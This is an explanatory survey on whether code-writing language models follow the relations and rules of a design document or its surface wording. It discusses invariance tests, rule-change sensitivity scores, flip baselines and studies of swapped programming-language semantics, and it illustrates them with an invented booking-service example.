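# Whether language models follow the structure of a design document or its surface patterns when they write code

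## What counts as following a design document's structure?

A design document is a text, often with diagrams, that sets out the parts of a program, how those parts relate and which rules they must obey. Engineers write such documents so that several people can build one system without each reading all of its code. Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, now write code from design documents too. The code is often plausible. The model may have used the document's organisation, or it may have matched familiar words such as "payments" and "database" to the code that usually surrounds them. For an ordinary design, both methods can produce the same program, so plausible code doesn't show which one the model used.

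### What a design document contains

The IEEE (2009) standard for software design descriptions defines four kinds of design element. Entities are the distinct parts of a design, such as modules, classes, data stores and the interfaces through which one part offers its operations to others. Relationships connect entities, as when one module contains or depends on another. Attributes record facts about an element, such as its name, type and purpose. Constraints are rules that one element imposes on another, and a conforming document must identify the source and target of each rule.

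*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) describes a small task-management service designed for coding agents to build. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs tests over many steps. The design has seven components, 25 routes through which outside programs can call the service, and six hard rules. One rule forbids its internal services from calling each other directly, so they publish events to a shared channel and other services react.

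Most of what developers write for agents is much shorter and has no diagram. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) studied the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session. They distinguished a "map", which lists where folders and files are, from a "rulebook", which specifies which parts may import which. From 3,602 files, they checked 41,090 map claims and only 184 dependency rules. A model can comply with a map by copying names from it, but a dependency rule also applies to files that nobody has written yet. If only the database folder may import the database library, for example, the model has to allow the import there and avoid it in every file outside that folder.

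### Layout, relations and scope

The "structure" of a design document can mean its layout (headings, order and lists), the relations it states, or the scope of its rules (where each one applies). The question about language models concerns relations and scope, and layout matters as a signal of them.

*Document Structure* (Power, Scott and Bouayad-Agha, 2003) makes a similar distinction between a text's message and its physical presentation in sections, paragraphs and bulleted lists, and argues for a level of description between the two. The same message can be presented in many ways, but presentation can also carry meaning. For example, a bullet point under the heading "Payments" applies to the payments module because of its position. An editor can move the whole section to the end of the document without losing any meaning, but moving the bullet alone out of the section would remove its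 connection to payments unless its text also named the module.

The scope of a design rule is easy to get wrong. The manual of ArchUnit, a library that tests the architecture of Java programs, gives the rule "Services should only be accessed by Controllers", but its executable version of the rule allows access from both controllers and other services. Someone who read only the English sentence could reasonably conclude that one service may not access another. An experimenter has to settle such questions before marking a model's code right or wrong.

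A surface feature is a property of the text that can change without changing the relations or the rules, such as a name, a choice of words, a position or a format. Canedo deliberately varied format, writing the same architecture as prose, as text-based diagrams in two notations, as a formal description of the routes and as typed code interfaces with rules. These versions are not quite equivalent. The prose version forbids services from calling each other, while the typed version forbids them from importing each other's files. A service that received another service as an argument at start-up could call it without importing anything, which would break the prose rule but satisfy the typed one.

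### Why names fall on both sides of the line

Names in code are almost purely a surface feature. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed local variables and functions consistently, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, then compared the parsed programs to confirm that nothing else had changed. *When Names Disappear* (2025) also removes readable names while holding behaviour fixed, to measure how far a model's understanding of a program's purpose depends on them. No parser can confirm that a reworded design document still means the same thing, so a person has to judge.

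A good name also carries information. IEEE lets designers choose names that characterise the nature of an element, and a reader should learn something from the name "payments". *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that names give code models both meaning and shortcuts. Shen and colleagues therefore don't count every use of a name as an error. In one control, they took 317 variables whose type the surrounding code already determined and changed only the variable's name. The accuracy of three models changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Names mattered much less in this control than in the tasks where they supplied part of the answer.

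That control concerns code, but it suggests that an edited design document must still make clear what each module does after the module's name is removed. If a document never explains what the payments module is for, renaming the module removes information, and a resulting change in the model's code is not an error.

Names in an interface are a further difficulty because other code calls them. In *From What to How*, He, Chen and Cao (2026) gave models class diagrams for 30 Java projects and inspected the failures. One design let a user be an author, a reviewer and a co-chair at once, by attaching separate role objects to each user. A 70-billion-parameter model kept the names but changed the relation by making each role a subtype of user, so a user could hold only one. In another project, a larger model put an operation in the right class but called it `calculateTotalArtworkPrice()` instead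 of `calculateTotalPrice()`, so the test, which called the original name, failed. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so these cases are more useful as illustrations of the distinction than as measures of current ability. The second case also shows that a module renamed in the document for an experiment must also be renamed in the tests.

### A working definition, and a booking service

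A model follows a design document's structure to the extent that its code changes when a relation or rule in the document changes, and stays equivalent when only the wording changes. Two programs are equivalent if they have the same modules, dependencies and permissions once any renaming is undone, even if their individual lines differ.

Take a design document for a small booking service:

> Orders accepts a booking and decides its status. Payments charges the customer's card and reports the result to orders. Notices sends the customer a confirmation. Only orders writes to the database.

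A rewording edit changes the text but leaves every relation and rule unchanged. Here it renames the modules orders, payments and notices to amber, birch and cedar throughout, and reorders the sections. Each module keeps its description, so amber still accepts bookings, and the rule becomes "Only amber writes to the database."

A rule edit changes one relation or rule and as few words as possible. Here it replaces "orders" with "payments" in the last sentence, which becomes "Only payments writes to the database." Orders can no longer write to the database, payments now can, and notices still can't. The new design is slightly odd, which is useful because a model that copied familiar booking systems would tend to let orders write instead.

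| Kind of model | Original document | After the rewording edit | After the rule edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-follower | Database writes only in orders | The same program, with the writes in amber | Database writes only in payments; orders hands it the bookings to save |
| Name-matcher | Database writes in orders, because code with that name usually saves records | Writes in an arbitrary module or in several, because the names give no cue | Writes still in orders |
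| Model that ignores the document | A stock booking program in which every module saves its own records | The same stock program | The same stock program |

A model that follows the structure and one that matches names write the same code from the original document, so a good result there can't distinguish them. A model that ignores the document passes the rewording edit, and only the rule edit reveals the problem. A model could also pass the rule edit with a cruder shortcut, by assigning database writes to whichever module name is next to the word "writes". Another rewording, such as "Payments and notices leave every database write to orders," would reveal this shortcut. Real models probably mix these habits, so the definition treats following the structure as a matter of degree.

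Someone then has to find out which module writes to the database. *ContextCov* (2026), which turns agents' instruction files into automatic checks, separates rules that a program can verify from file locations and imports from rules that require a judgement about what the code is meant to do. The booking rule falls between the two. A check on imports would be too strict, because the payments module may still read from the database, so the checker has to look for operations that insert, update or delete records. Even then, the payments module could send its own database commands through a general-purpose function in the orders module, which would follow the rule's wording but not its purpose.

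The cleanest test has the agent start from an empty folder, with no existing code to copy. Ghimire and Damian confirmed that 33 of their 184 dependency rules were already broken on the day developers wrote them, usually by older code. An agent that breaks such a rule may be copying the code around it, and in that case its failure would be little evidence of how it reads documents.

### How a model turns the document into code

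A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. "Orders" may be a single token, while a long function name takes several. The model processes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Early in the stack, the hidden state for "orders" reflects little beyond the word itself. Later layers add information from the surrounding text, so the hidden state may also reflect that orders is the module with permission to write. Researchers look for such information with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from hidden states.

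Attention mixes information across tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads, and for each token a head computes attention weights, numbers that set how much that token draws on each of the others. In models that generate text, a token can usually draw only on itself and earlier tokens. While the model writes a database command, one head might draw heavily on the rule about orders and another on the word "database" alone. Researchers can't tell from a large weight how the model used the information, so they test this by replacing part of a hidden state and observing whether the code changes.

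A language model writes code one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes how a separate checker can set the probability of forbidden tokens to zero during this process. Without such a checker, the model has no built-in mechanism that guarantees compliance with a constraint (Li, 2025, *AdapTrack*). A rule in the design document, such as "Only orders writes to the database", enters the model as more tokens and competes with everything the model has learned about booking systems. Because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, two runs on the same document can produce different programs. A fair experiment therefore compares the change after an edit to the document with the ordinary variation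 between repeated runs.

Researchers mostly judge the resulting code by running tests. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of tasks for which the model's first solution passes all the tests. He and colleagues estimated it by generating ten solutions per project and taking the fraction that passed, so three passes count as 0.3. Held-out tests are used only for grading, and the model never sees them.

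Test scores can miss structure entirely. A customer of a booking service sees the same booking, charge and confirmation whichever module writes to the database. In *The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent rebuilt 29 Python libraries, either from a short statement of intent alone or with requirements and an architecture document added. The rebuilt libraries passed 33.7% of held-out tests without the added documents and 35.8% with them, which was not a significant difference. Agreement with the original division into modules, on a scale from 0 to 1, nevertheless rose from 0.54 to 0.63. This rise shows that the documents influenced how the agent organised the code, but not that the agent followed the relations they described, because another model had written the documents from the original code and they could include the names of its modules.

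The possible tests depend on access to the model. Outside researchers can only send text to a closed model and read its output, so they are mostly limited to editing the design document and comparing the resulting code. To examine attention weights and hidden states, they need the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A study by He and colleagues tested five models with public weights, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, and two closed GPT models. Outsiders could test all seven with edited documents but could examine the internals of only the five open ones. Any claim that a closed model works the same way internally is an extrapolation from the open ones.

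## Does the code change when only the wording of a specification changes?

The most direct way to detect that a model relies on surface features is an invariance test. An experimenter changes only the wording of the specification, such as by renaming "orders" to "amber" in the booking service, and checks whether the model's new code is equivalent to the old.

Published versions of this test use much smaller specifications, usually a description of one function or one competition problem. For each task, the experimenter runs tests on the code the model writes from the original specification and on the code it writes from the edited one. A task that changes from pass to fail, or from fail to pass, is a flip.

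### Telling a flip from noise

Repeated runs on the same text can give different results, so a different result after an edit doesn't prove that the edit caused it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Comparing two versions of the same task removes much of the data noise but leaves the prediction noise. The experimenter therefore needs a baseline count of the tasks whose results differ even when nothing of substance has changed.

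Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model faces 1,000 tasks. It always solves 300, never solves another 500, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 200. On the first run it passes 400 tasks, 100 of them by luck. On a second run with identical text, about 50 of those 100 fail, and about 50 of the 100 borderline tasks that failed the first time pass.

| Comparison with the first run (invented numbers) | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Net change |
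|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, run again | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Rewording A | 52 | 49 | −3 |
| Rewording B | 90 | 50 | −40 |
| Rewording C | 90 | 88 | −2 |

Further runs on the same text would put either count between about 40 and 60, so rewording A had no detectable effect. Rewording B did harm. Rewording C changed the outcome of many tasks, but the gains and losses cancelled out. The ratio of the two counts is close to 1 for both A and C, so the ratio alone can't distinguish a harmless edit from one that changes many outcomes in both directions. Telling them apart requires comparing the total number of flips with the baseline.

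Many researchers avoid random variation with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. Identical text should then produce identical code, so repeated runs would show no flips. But almost any change to the text may still flip the result on a borderline task, so the right baseline under greedy decoding is a trivial edit, such as an extra space. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) supports this view with evidence from tasks outside coding, where different kinds of small edit, including replacing spaces with tabs, had largely interchangeable effects, as if each merely added noise.

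Baselines cost more to run with a coding agent. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimated that running everything three times would cost about $7,500. It instead ran each of eight unmodified settings three times and judged most of its changes against the spread of those runs. This works only if a change doesn't itself make the agent more erratic. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) also repeats runs on unmodified projects, although its edits alter existing code and leave the specification unchanged.

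### Vaguer wording in short and long task descriptions

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of wording in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*. They gave ten models two sets of Python tasks. HumanEval has 164 short functions, each with a signature (the function's name and inputs) and a description averaging 231 characters. From LiveCodeBench, they used 1,055 long competition problems, each with a prose description, explicit limits on the input, a required format and worked examples. Eight of the models have public weights and 7 to 34 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, are closed models from 2025.

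GPT-5-mini made three edited versions of each description where possible. The first could rename functions and their inputs, and used vaguer words, so "sort" might become "arrange". The second removed one constraint, such as a limit or an ordering rule. The third added typing and formatting errors. A separate model checked the edits. Three researchers also reviewed a sample of 100 and judged that 97% followed the instructions for that type of edit.

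The edits that make the wording vaguer only roughly count as rewording, because some also change or remove information. In one problem, "distinct positive integers" became "different positive numbers", which on a strict reading allows fractions. In another, the function `intersperse` became `place_between` and lost its input type annotations. Removing a constraint changes what the document requires, not just how it is worded, so a model that then writes different code may be reading it correctly.

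| Edit | Average change in pass@1, HumanEval | Average change in pass@1, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
| One constraint removed | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.1 points | −0.4 points |

(The paper's text gives −1.5 for typing errors on HumanEval, but its results for the ten models average −1.1.)

Missing information did more damage than vague vocabulary, which fits an earlier experiment on beginners' prompts. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) substituted technical terms in students' descriptions of programs. It found that poor vocabulary was correlated with failure but did not cause it, and that the information in a prompt predicted success.

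Larger models weren't consistently less affected by vaguer wording. It lowered the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's HumanEval score by 1.3 points, but GPT-5-mini's by 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 6.7.

### Paraphrase, new names and the tests that call them

The vaguer wording both paraphrased the description and renamed the function. To separate the two effects, Akli and colleagues also ran a version of HumanEval that paraphrased the description but kept the original function name. Paraphrasing lowered the ten models' scores by 3.9 points on average, and renaming lowered them by another 3.2. These averages correct an error in the table's row for DeepSeek-Coder-33B, which scored 72.0% on the original, 73.2% with the paraphrase and 68.3% with both changes. Paraphrasing therefore raised its score by 1.2 points and renaming lowered it by 4.9, but the table gives −3.7 and +1.2.

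The averages combine very different results for individual models. Renaming the function lowered DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's score by 9.1 points, which the researchers interpret as a sign that small models use function names to retrieve memorised code. But renaming also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by 7.3 points, while paraphrasing alone did not lower it at all. CodeLlama-34B scored 3.6 points higher with the new name than with the paraphrase alone.

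Some of the losses may simply come from mismatched function names. HumanEval's tests call each function by its original name. If the description asks for `place_between` and the model writes it, a test that calls `intersperse` will fail even if the code is otherwise correct. Akli and colleagues left the tests unchanged and don't explain how they handled renamed functions. The mismatch can't have been routine, because the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lost nothing from renaming. But occasional mismatches could still matter, since Claude Sonnet 4's loss amounts to 12 tasks.

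*Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) applied the same edits to a third set of tasks, MBPP, which consists of short requests such as "Write a function to sort a given matrix". These descriptions give as little detail as HumanEval's, but they contain little code to rename. Vaguer wording lowered scores by 1.5 to 3.2 points. The researchers attribute the smaller drop to MBPP's informal style, but it would also be expected if new function names caused much of the trouble on HumanEval. LiveCodeBench mostly avoids the naming problem because its tests give a program input and check its printed output.

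Anyone who repeats the experiment could settle the matter by translating the new names back before running the tests.

### Does a longer specification protect the model?

Akli and colleagues found that vaguer wording repaired an average of two HumanEval solutions for every five it broke, a ratio of 0.40. On LiveCodeBench, the average ratio was 0.99, or about one repair for every breakage. They conclude that LiveCodeBench's descriptions repeat the same information in several places, so a model can still find it when one of those places is damaged.

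A model could plausibly infer some deleted constraints from a worked example. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of distinct positive integers in which no two different elements add up to k. The edit deleted "distinct positive" but left an example that gives 18 as the answer for five elements and k = 4. The array 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 has that sum, so a model could work out that the integers must be distinct and positive.

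The net change on LiveCodeBench was low because the vaguer wording turned almost as many failing solutions into passes as it broke, not because the models ignored the edit. Before the edit, the ten models had about 2,576 passing solutions between them on LiveCodeBench, and the edit broke 429 of these, or 17%. On HumanEval it broke a similar share, 195 of 1,199, or 16%. But LiveCodeBench had many more failing solutions, nearly 8,000, and the edit turned 411 of them into passes.

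The paper doesn't separately report how many flips a trivial edit like adding typing errors causes, but its data allow an estimate. A table of test coverage lists 1,001 repairs and 1,154 breakages on LiveCodeBench for all edits combined. Subtracting those caused by vaguer wording and removed constraints leaves 296 repairs and 338 breakages. These almost certainly come from the typing errors, because the net loss of 42 solutions closely matches the drop in pass@1 the paper reports for that edit.

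| Edit (LiveCodeBench, ten models together) | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Total flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | 429 | 411 | 840 |
| One constraint removed | 387 | 294 | 681 |
| Typing and formatting errors | 338 | 296 | 634 |

Typing errors therefore caused three quarters as many flips as vaguer wording did. Some of the typing errors corrupted or dropped part of the text, so a baseline with more trivial edits might show fewer flips. But most of the flips from vaguer wording could be due to the ordinary instability of borderline tasks.

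A rough calculation helps with the balance between the columns. If each of n flips is equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √n. For 840 flips that is about 29, and the observed difference is 18, so noise explains it easily. For 681 flips it is about 26, and the difference is 93, which suggests that removing a constraint did real harm even on LiveCodeBench. On HumanEval, vaguer wording produced 274 flips with a difference of 116, seven times the standard deviation of about 17. The calculation treats flips as independent, which isn't quite true when ten models attempt the same tasks, but the HumanEval result is far too large for that to matter. (The headline ratio of 0.99 also averages ten separate ratios. Pooling the flips gives 0.96 for vaguer wording, and for removed constraints it lowers the figure from 0.89 to 0.76.)

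Akli and colleagues also measured attention weights in the last layer. On HumanEval, models placed 60 to 86% of their attention on the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30 to 50% went to the format instructions and worked examples, which the edits left mostly intact. This fits the idea that models fall back on repeated information, but attention weights alone can't show that a model used what it attended to. The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, in their tests and in how likely the models were to have seen them in training. Removing the worked examples from LiveCodeBench and repeating the edits would test this explanation more fairly.

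Design documents are long, but they may not benefit from this kind of repetition. The document may say only once which module writes to the database, and a worked example of a booking wouldn't show it.

### Does familiar wording trigger memorised solutions?

Akli and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in the LiveCodeBench tasks where results improved, certain words had led the model to a memorised but wrong solution, and vaguer words forced it to work from the problem itself.

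Their best example concerns exchanging money between countries in a fixed order. The original text used the word "currency", and the model processed the exchanges from last to first, so money gained in an early exchange never reached the later ones and the program printed 3 instead of 5. When the text used "resource" instead, the model worked from first to last and got the right answer. The researchers suggest that "currency" evokes financial conversions that people work out in reverse. In another problem, about visiting every city by the shortest route, deleting an upper limit on road lengths led a model to replace an incorrect formula with the correct one.

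Each of these explanations rests on only one solution from before the edit and one from after it. Randomly sampling twenty solutions with "currency" in the specification and twenty with "resource" would show whether the word made a difference.

The wider evidence has a selection problem. The researchers picked out 69 tasks where vaguer wording had repaired the solutions of at least two models. They call 33 of these "clean" because the edit broke none of the other models' solutions. The 69 tasks have 154 repairs and 50 breakages, but a surplus of repairs is expected in tasks chosen for their repairs. If each model's repairs had fallen on tasks at random, about 58 tasks would still have improved in two or more models, compared with the 69 found. For removed constraints, the expected number is about 31, and the researchers found 27. These expected numbers are probably too low, since the same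 tasks tend to be borderline for different models.

The researchers then assigned a cause to each repair by hand. For vaguer wording, they examined the 52 repairs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had the most favourable ratio of the ten models. They attributed 14 to the renaming of variables that had triggered a memorised solution, 14 to more general terms that prompted a better algorithm, and only 3 to chance or unclear causes. For removed constraints, they examined 54 repairs by Claude Sonnet 4 and could not identify a cause for 4. If typing errors produce three quarters as many flips as vaguer wording does, 3 in 52 looks much too low for chance. A person who knows that the solution improved can usually find a difference in the text that might explain it. Mixing in repairs caused by typing errors, without telling the annotators which were which, would show how often they find a cause that isn't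 there. Akli and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and say that controlled experiments are needed to confirm the causes.

*Learned or Memorized?* (2026) uses a similar inference on a larger scale. It measures memorisation in eight code models by how sensitive they are to small changes in the input. The same difficulty arises here, since a model may be sensitive because it memorised a solution or because the task was at the limit of its ability.

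Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, devised a more specific test. They changed one piece of logic in a task's reference solution and wrote a new description to match, keeping it close to the original. A model that retrieves the old solution should now fail, and its code should still resemble the old answer. Similarity alone would prove little, because correct programs often share the same standard parts. Failure alone could mean that the new task was harder. Their index therefore multiplies the two:

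Index = average similarity to the old solution × relative drop in accuracy

As an invented example, if the similarity is 0.6 and accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the relative drop is 0.25 and the index is 0.15. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, the index fell from 0.072 for the smallest general-purpose Qwen 2.5 model to zero for the one with 32 billion parameters. The larger model's code often still resembled the old solution, but the model adapted the part that mattered. The coding version of the same model scored 0.035, and the index stayed well above zero on BigCodeBench, a harder set of tasks. Further training on reference solutions could raise the index considerably on tasks outside the training set.

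This is better evidence of retrieval than a flip after a rewording, and it suggests that the problem is real but varies with the model and task. However, Zhang and colleagues caution that a high index doesn't prove that the original task was in the training data.

### Earlier paraphrase tests and retold problems

Researchers had measured sensitivity to wording for several years before these studies. *ReCode* (2022) introduced more than 30 kinds of edit to descriptions, function names and code layout, and human reviewers judged that over 90% of the edited tasks kept their meaning. Its evaluation, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reprints, used greedy decoding and counted a task only if the model solved all five edited versions. A model can score low on this measure without being especially sensitive to wording. If it had an independent 80% chance of solving each version, it would solve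 all five only 33% of the time.

*NLPerturbator* (2024) tested wording changes that developers might make in practice. The edits reduced the scores of six code models by 4.8 to 6.1% on average and by 21.2% in the worst case. Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2025) recount one of its examples, in which repeating the word "it" made the StarCoder model write incorrect code. A second "it" seems unlikely to disturb any structure or memorised solution, so this looks more like a task that StarCoder could only just solve and that any edit might have made it fail.

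Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, had a small Llama model retell 100 competition problems as stories or games, or move them to another subject, so that a list of integers might become daily revenue. Changing the subject is close to renaming the modules of a design document. The researchers also added irrelevant constraints, altered the examples and reversed some of the goals, which changes more than the wording.

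Neither of the paper's headline figures, a loss of 42.1 points and a gain of 35.3, is safe to use. The gain is for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on problems with altered examples, where the paper reports an overall score of 54.3%. But the same model scored 45.5% on easy problems, 28.0% on medium ones and 11.8% on hard ones, and the overall score can't be higher than the highest of these. The results on the unedited problems imply that there were 33 easy, 50 medium and 17 hard problems, which would make the overall score 31% and the gain 12 points. Akli and colleagues nevertheless cite the 35.3-point gain as a benefit of retelling problems as narratives.

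The tables consistently show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse on the retold problems, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance changed little. In one game version, Claude's code was similar but had a small mistake: it read a passenger's age from the wrong two characters of a record.

### Format, headings and order

Formatting can change a model's answers even when every word stays the same. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. The prompts contained a few solved examples and didn't ask for code. How well a format worked for one model was a poor predictor of how well it worked for another.

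The measured effect on code ranges from none to very large. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024) includes HumanEval scores for four models with prompts in Markdown, YAML and JSON. One model scored 86.6% with both Markdown and JSON, while another fell from 75.6% with Markdown to 22.0% with JSON. A drop that large may reflect how the model formatted its answers more than how it solved the problems.

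Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They converted HumanEval's descriptions to the same three formats without changing the wording of the tasks, and asked GPT-4o to solve every version ten times. The new formats, especially JSON, brought only minor gains in correctness. The conversion also fixed inconsistencies in the original prompts, so the change of format may not explain all of the improvement. GPT-4o did significantly worse on a fifth version, whose descriptions another language model had rewritten. Automatic rewriting can change or omit details, so this result isn't clear evidence that GPT-4o handles changes in wording badly.

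The best format also depends on the model. In *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language* (2025), Markdown helped GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral but hurt GPT-4o mini and Phi-3. An experiment that gives every model the same format may therefore partly measure how well that format suits each model.

None of these studies reorders a specification's sections or rewrites its headings, and there appears to be no published test of either for code generation. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) comes closest. It compares people who prompted a model freely with people who first filled in a structured template. But the template also made its users write down requirements they might otherwise have left out, so the content changed along with the layout.

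A test on the booking service would require moving the payments section or changing its heading without changing the content, and then checking which module writes to the database.

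## Does the code change when a rule changes and the wording barely does?

A model that ignores the design document passes every invariance test. Detecting such a model requires a sensitivity test, in which the experimenter changes a rule and checks whether the code changes to match.

The edited rule should go against convention, because a model may write conventional code by default but is unlikely to write unconventional code unless it used the rule.

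### Scoring the response to a changed rule

Call the original rule A and the edited rule B. The sensitivity score is a difference between two shares:

Score = share of programs that fit B when the document contains B − share that fit B when the document contains A

A model that always follows the rule scores 1, and a model whose code is unaffected by the edit scores 0. The subtraction matters because a model may write code that fits B whichever rule it is given. For example, a model that always lets only payments write to the database would comply with "Only payments writes to the database" every time but still score 0.

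In the booking service, rule A lets only the orders module write to the database, and rule B lets only the payments module do so. Suppose an experimenter generates 100 programs from the design document with rule A, 100 from the version with rule B, and 100 with no design document, from a one-line request for a booking service with modules called orders, payments and notices. The table shows invented results for three models.

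| Model (invented numbers) | No document: only orders writes | Rule A: only orders writes | Rule A: only payments writes | Rule B: only payments writes | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 70% | 95% | 0% | 88% | 0.88 |
| Follows it sometimes | 70% | 94% | 1% | 31% | 0.30 |
| Ignores the document | 93% | 94% | 1% | 1% | 0.00 |

All three models comply with rule A almost equally often because even the third model, when given no document, writes the conventional design that rule A requires 93% of the time. The condition with no document also confirms that rule B is the unconventional one for these models, which the experimenter would otherwise have to guess.

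Suppose that 52 of the second model's 69 failing programs under rule B still let only the orders module write, while the other 17 let both modules write. A model relying on convention would produce programs like the 52. The 17 suggest that the model processed the rule but applied it incompletely. The score counts both kinds as failures, so the experimenter should report them separately.

Sampling error is manageable with 100 programs per condition, since the standard error of the second model's score is about 0.05. With only 20 programs, it would be about 0.11, and a score of 0.30 would be much less certain.

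### Swapped function names and counterfactual tasks

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this kind on Python code. The test used 1,000 functions from public repositories, each with a short written description. A line inserted before each function swapped two of Python's built-in functions, such as `len, print = print, len`. After that line, `print` returns the length of a list and `len` displays text, so the rest of the code has to swap the two names as well.

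The researchers compared the probability a model assigned to the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability it assigned to the corrected code. Every model they tested this way assigned the wrong version a higher probability every time. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, the gap tended to be wider for larger models.

The chat models of the time didn't provide these probabilities, so the researchers showed the models both versions and asked which was correct. Anthropic's models chose correctly in 10 to 18% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in fewer than 4%. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so confusion alone can't explain the results, and the familiar code must have drawn the models towards the wrong answer.

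*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied the same idea more widely, with tasks that keep the usual procedure but change an assumption behind it. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), it used 11 such tasks and tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. The models did substantially worse under the changed assumptions but usually better than chance, so they had some of the general skill. The experiment also checked whether the models understood the changed assumption. GPT-4 usually passed this check but still did worse on the task.

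*SpecEval* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "counterfactual" differently. It tested six models on 204 Java programs with formal specifications, and its counterfactual analysis makes edits that preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming variables or flipping the branches of a condition. The analysis therefore tests for invariance, and it concerns how models read code rather than how they write it.

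Another part of *SpecEval* is closer to a sensitivity test. The researchers created incorrect specifications by changing a variable or an operator, or by replacing "for all" with "there exists", and asked models whether each specification matched the program. They ran checks to confirm that each altered specification was wrong, and edited it again if it wasn't. Someone preparing rule edits for a design document could check them the same way, because a small change in wording sometimes leaves the requirement unchanged.

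### Changing the rules of a programming language

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how newer models handle conflicts between stated rules and familiar meanings. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small programming language that looks like C. Each prompt contains a program and the language's formal semantics, a numbered set of rules that define what every instruction does. The model must give the final value of each variable.

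The researchers altered the language in two ways. The swapped version keeps the program text the same but exchanges the meanings of paired symbols: plus with minus, multiply with divide, less than with greater than, equal with unequal, and "and" with "or". The new-symbol version replaces every operator and keyword with a character from the rare Caucasian Albanian script, and the rules give each character the ordinary meaning of the symbol it replaced.

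A program that Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, use in a follow-up study makes the difference clear. It finds the whole-number square root of 10:

```
i = 1; n = 10;
while ((i * i) <= n) { i = (i + 1); ans = (ans + 1); }
```

Under the standard rules, the loop runs three times and `ans` ends at 3. Under the swapped rules, `i * i` means i divided by i, which is 1, and `<=` means "greater than or equal to". The loop condition becomes 1 ≥ 10, so the loop never runs and `ans` stays at 0. A model that reads the symbols as usual would answer 3. In the new-symbol version, the correct answer is still 3.

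Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the language's rules in two notations. The full set takes 36 rules in the K framework and 78 in small-step semantics, which breaks each calculation into smaller steps. They tested eleven models, the newest from 2025. The table shows results for six of them on 162 short programs adapted from human-written code, with meaningful variable names replaced by random strings. In cells with two numbers, the first is for K and the second is for small-step.

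| Model | No rules | Standard rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 32% | 29 / 25% | 4 / 5% | 12 / 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75% | 75 / 77% | 3 / 2% | 56 / 48% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 84% | 93 / 95% | 21 / 3% | 72 / 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98 / 98% | 71 / 7% | 82 / 86% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100 / 100% | 41 / 63% | 84 / 95% |
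| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99 / 100% | 79 / 79% | 94 / 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 100 / 99% | 97 / 98% | 94 / 100% |

The condition with no rules has the same purpose as the booking service with no document. GPT-5-mini solved every program without any rules because it had already learned how C-like languages behave, so its near-perfect score under the standard rules is not evidence that it used them.

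The swapped scores are much more informative, and they nearly determine the sensitivity score. A model that is almost always right under the standard rules can't also be giving the swapped answers under those rules, unless both sets of rules lead to the same result for a program. The sensitivity score is therefore about 0.8 for GPT-5-mini and close to 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama's is at most 0.03 when it works step by step, although it solved three quarters of the programs under the standard rules.

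QwQ solved 71% of the swapped programs when the rules were in K notation and 7% when they were in small-step notation. Both sets of rules define the same language, so most of its apparent ability to follow them depended on how they were written.

### Why familiar meanings are a likely cause

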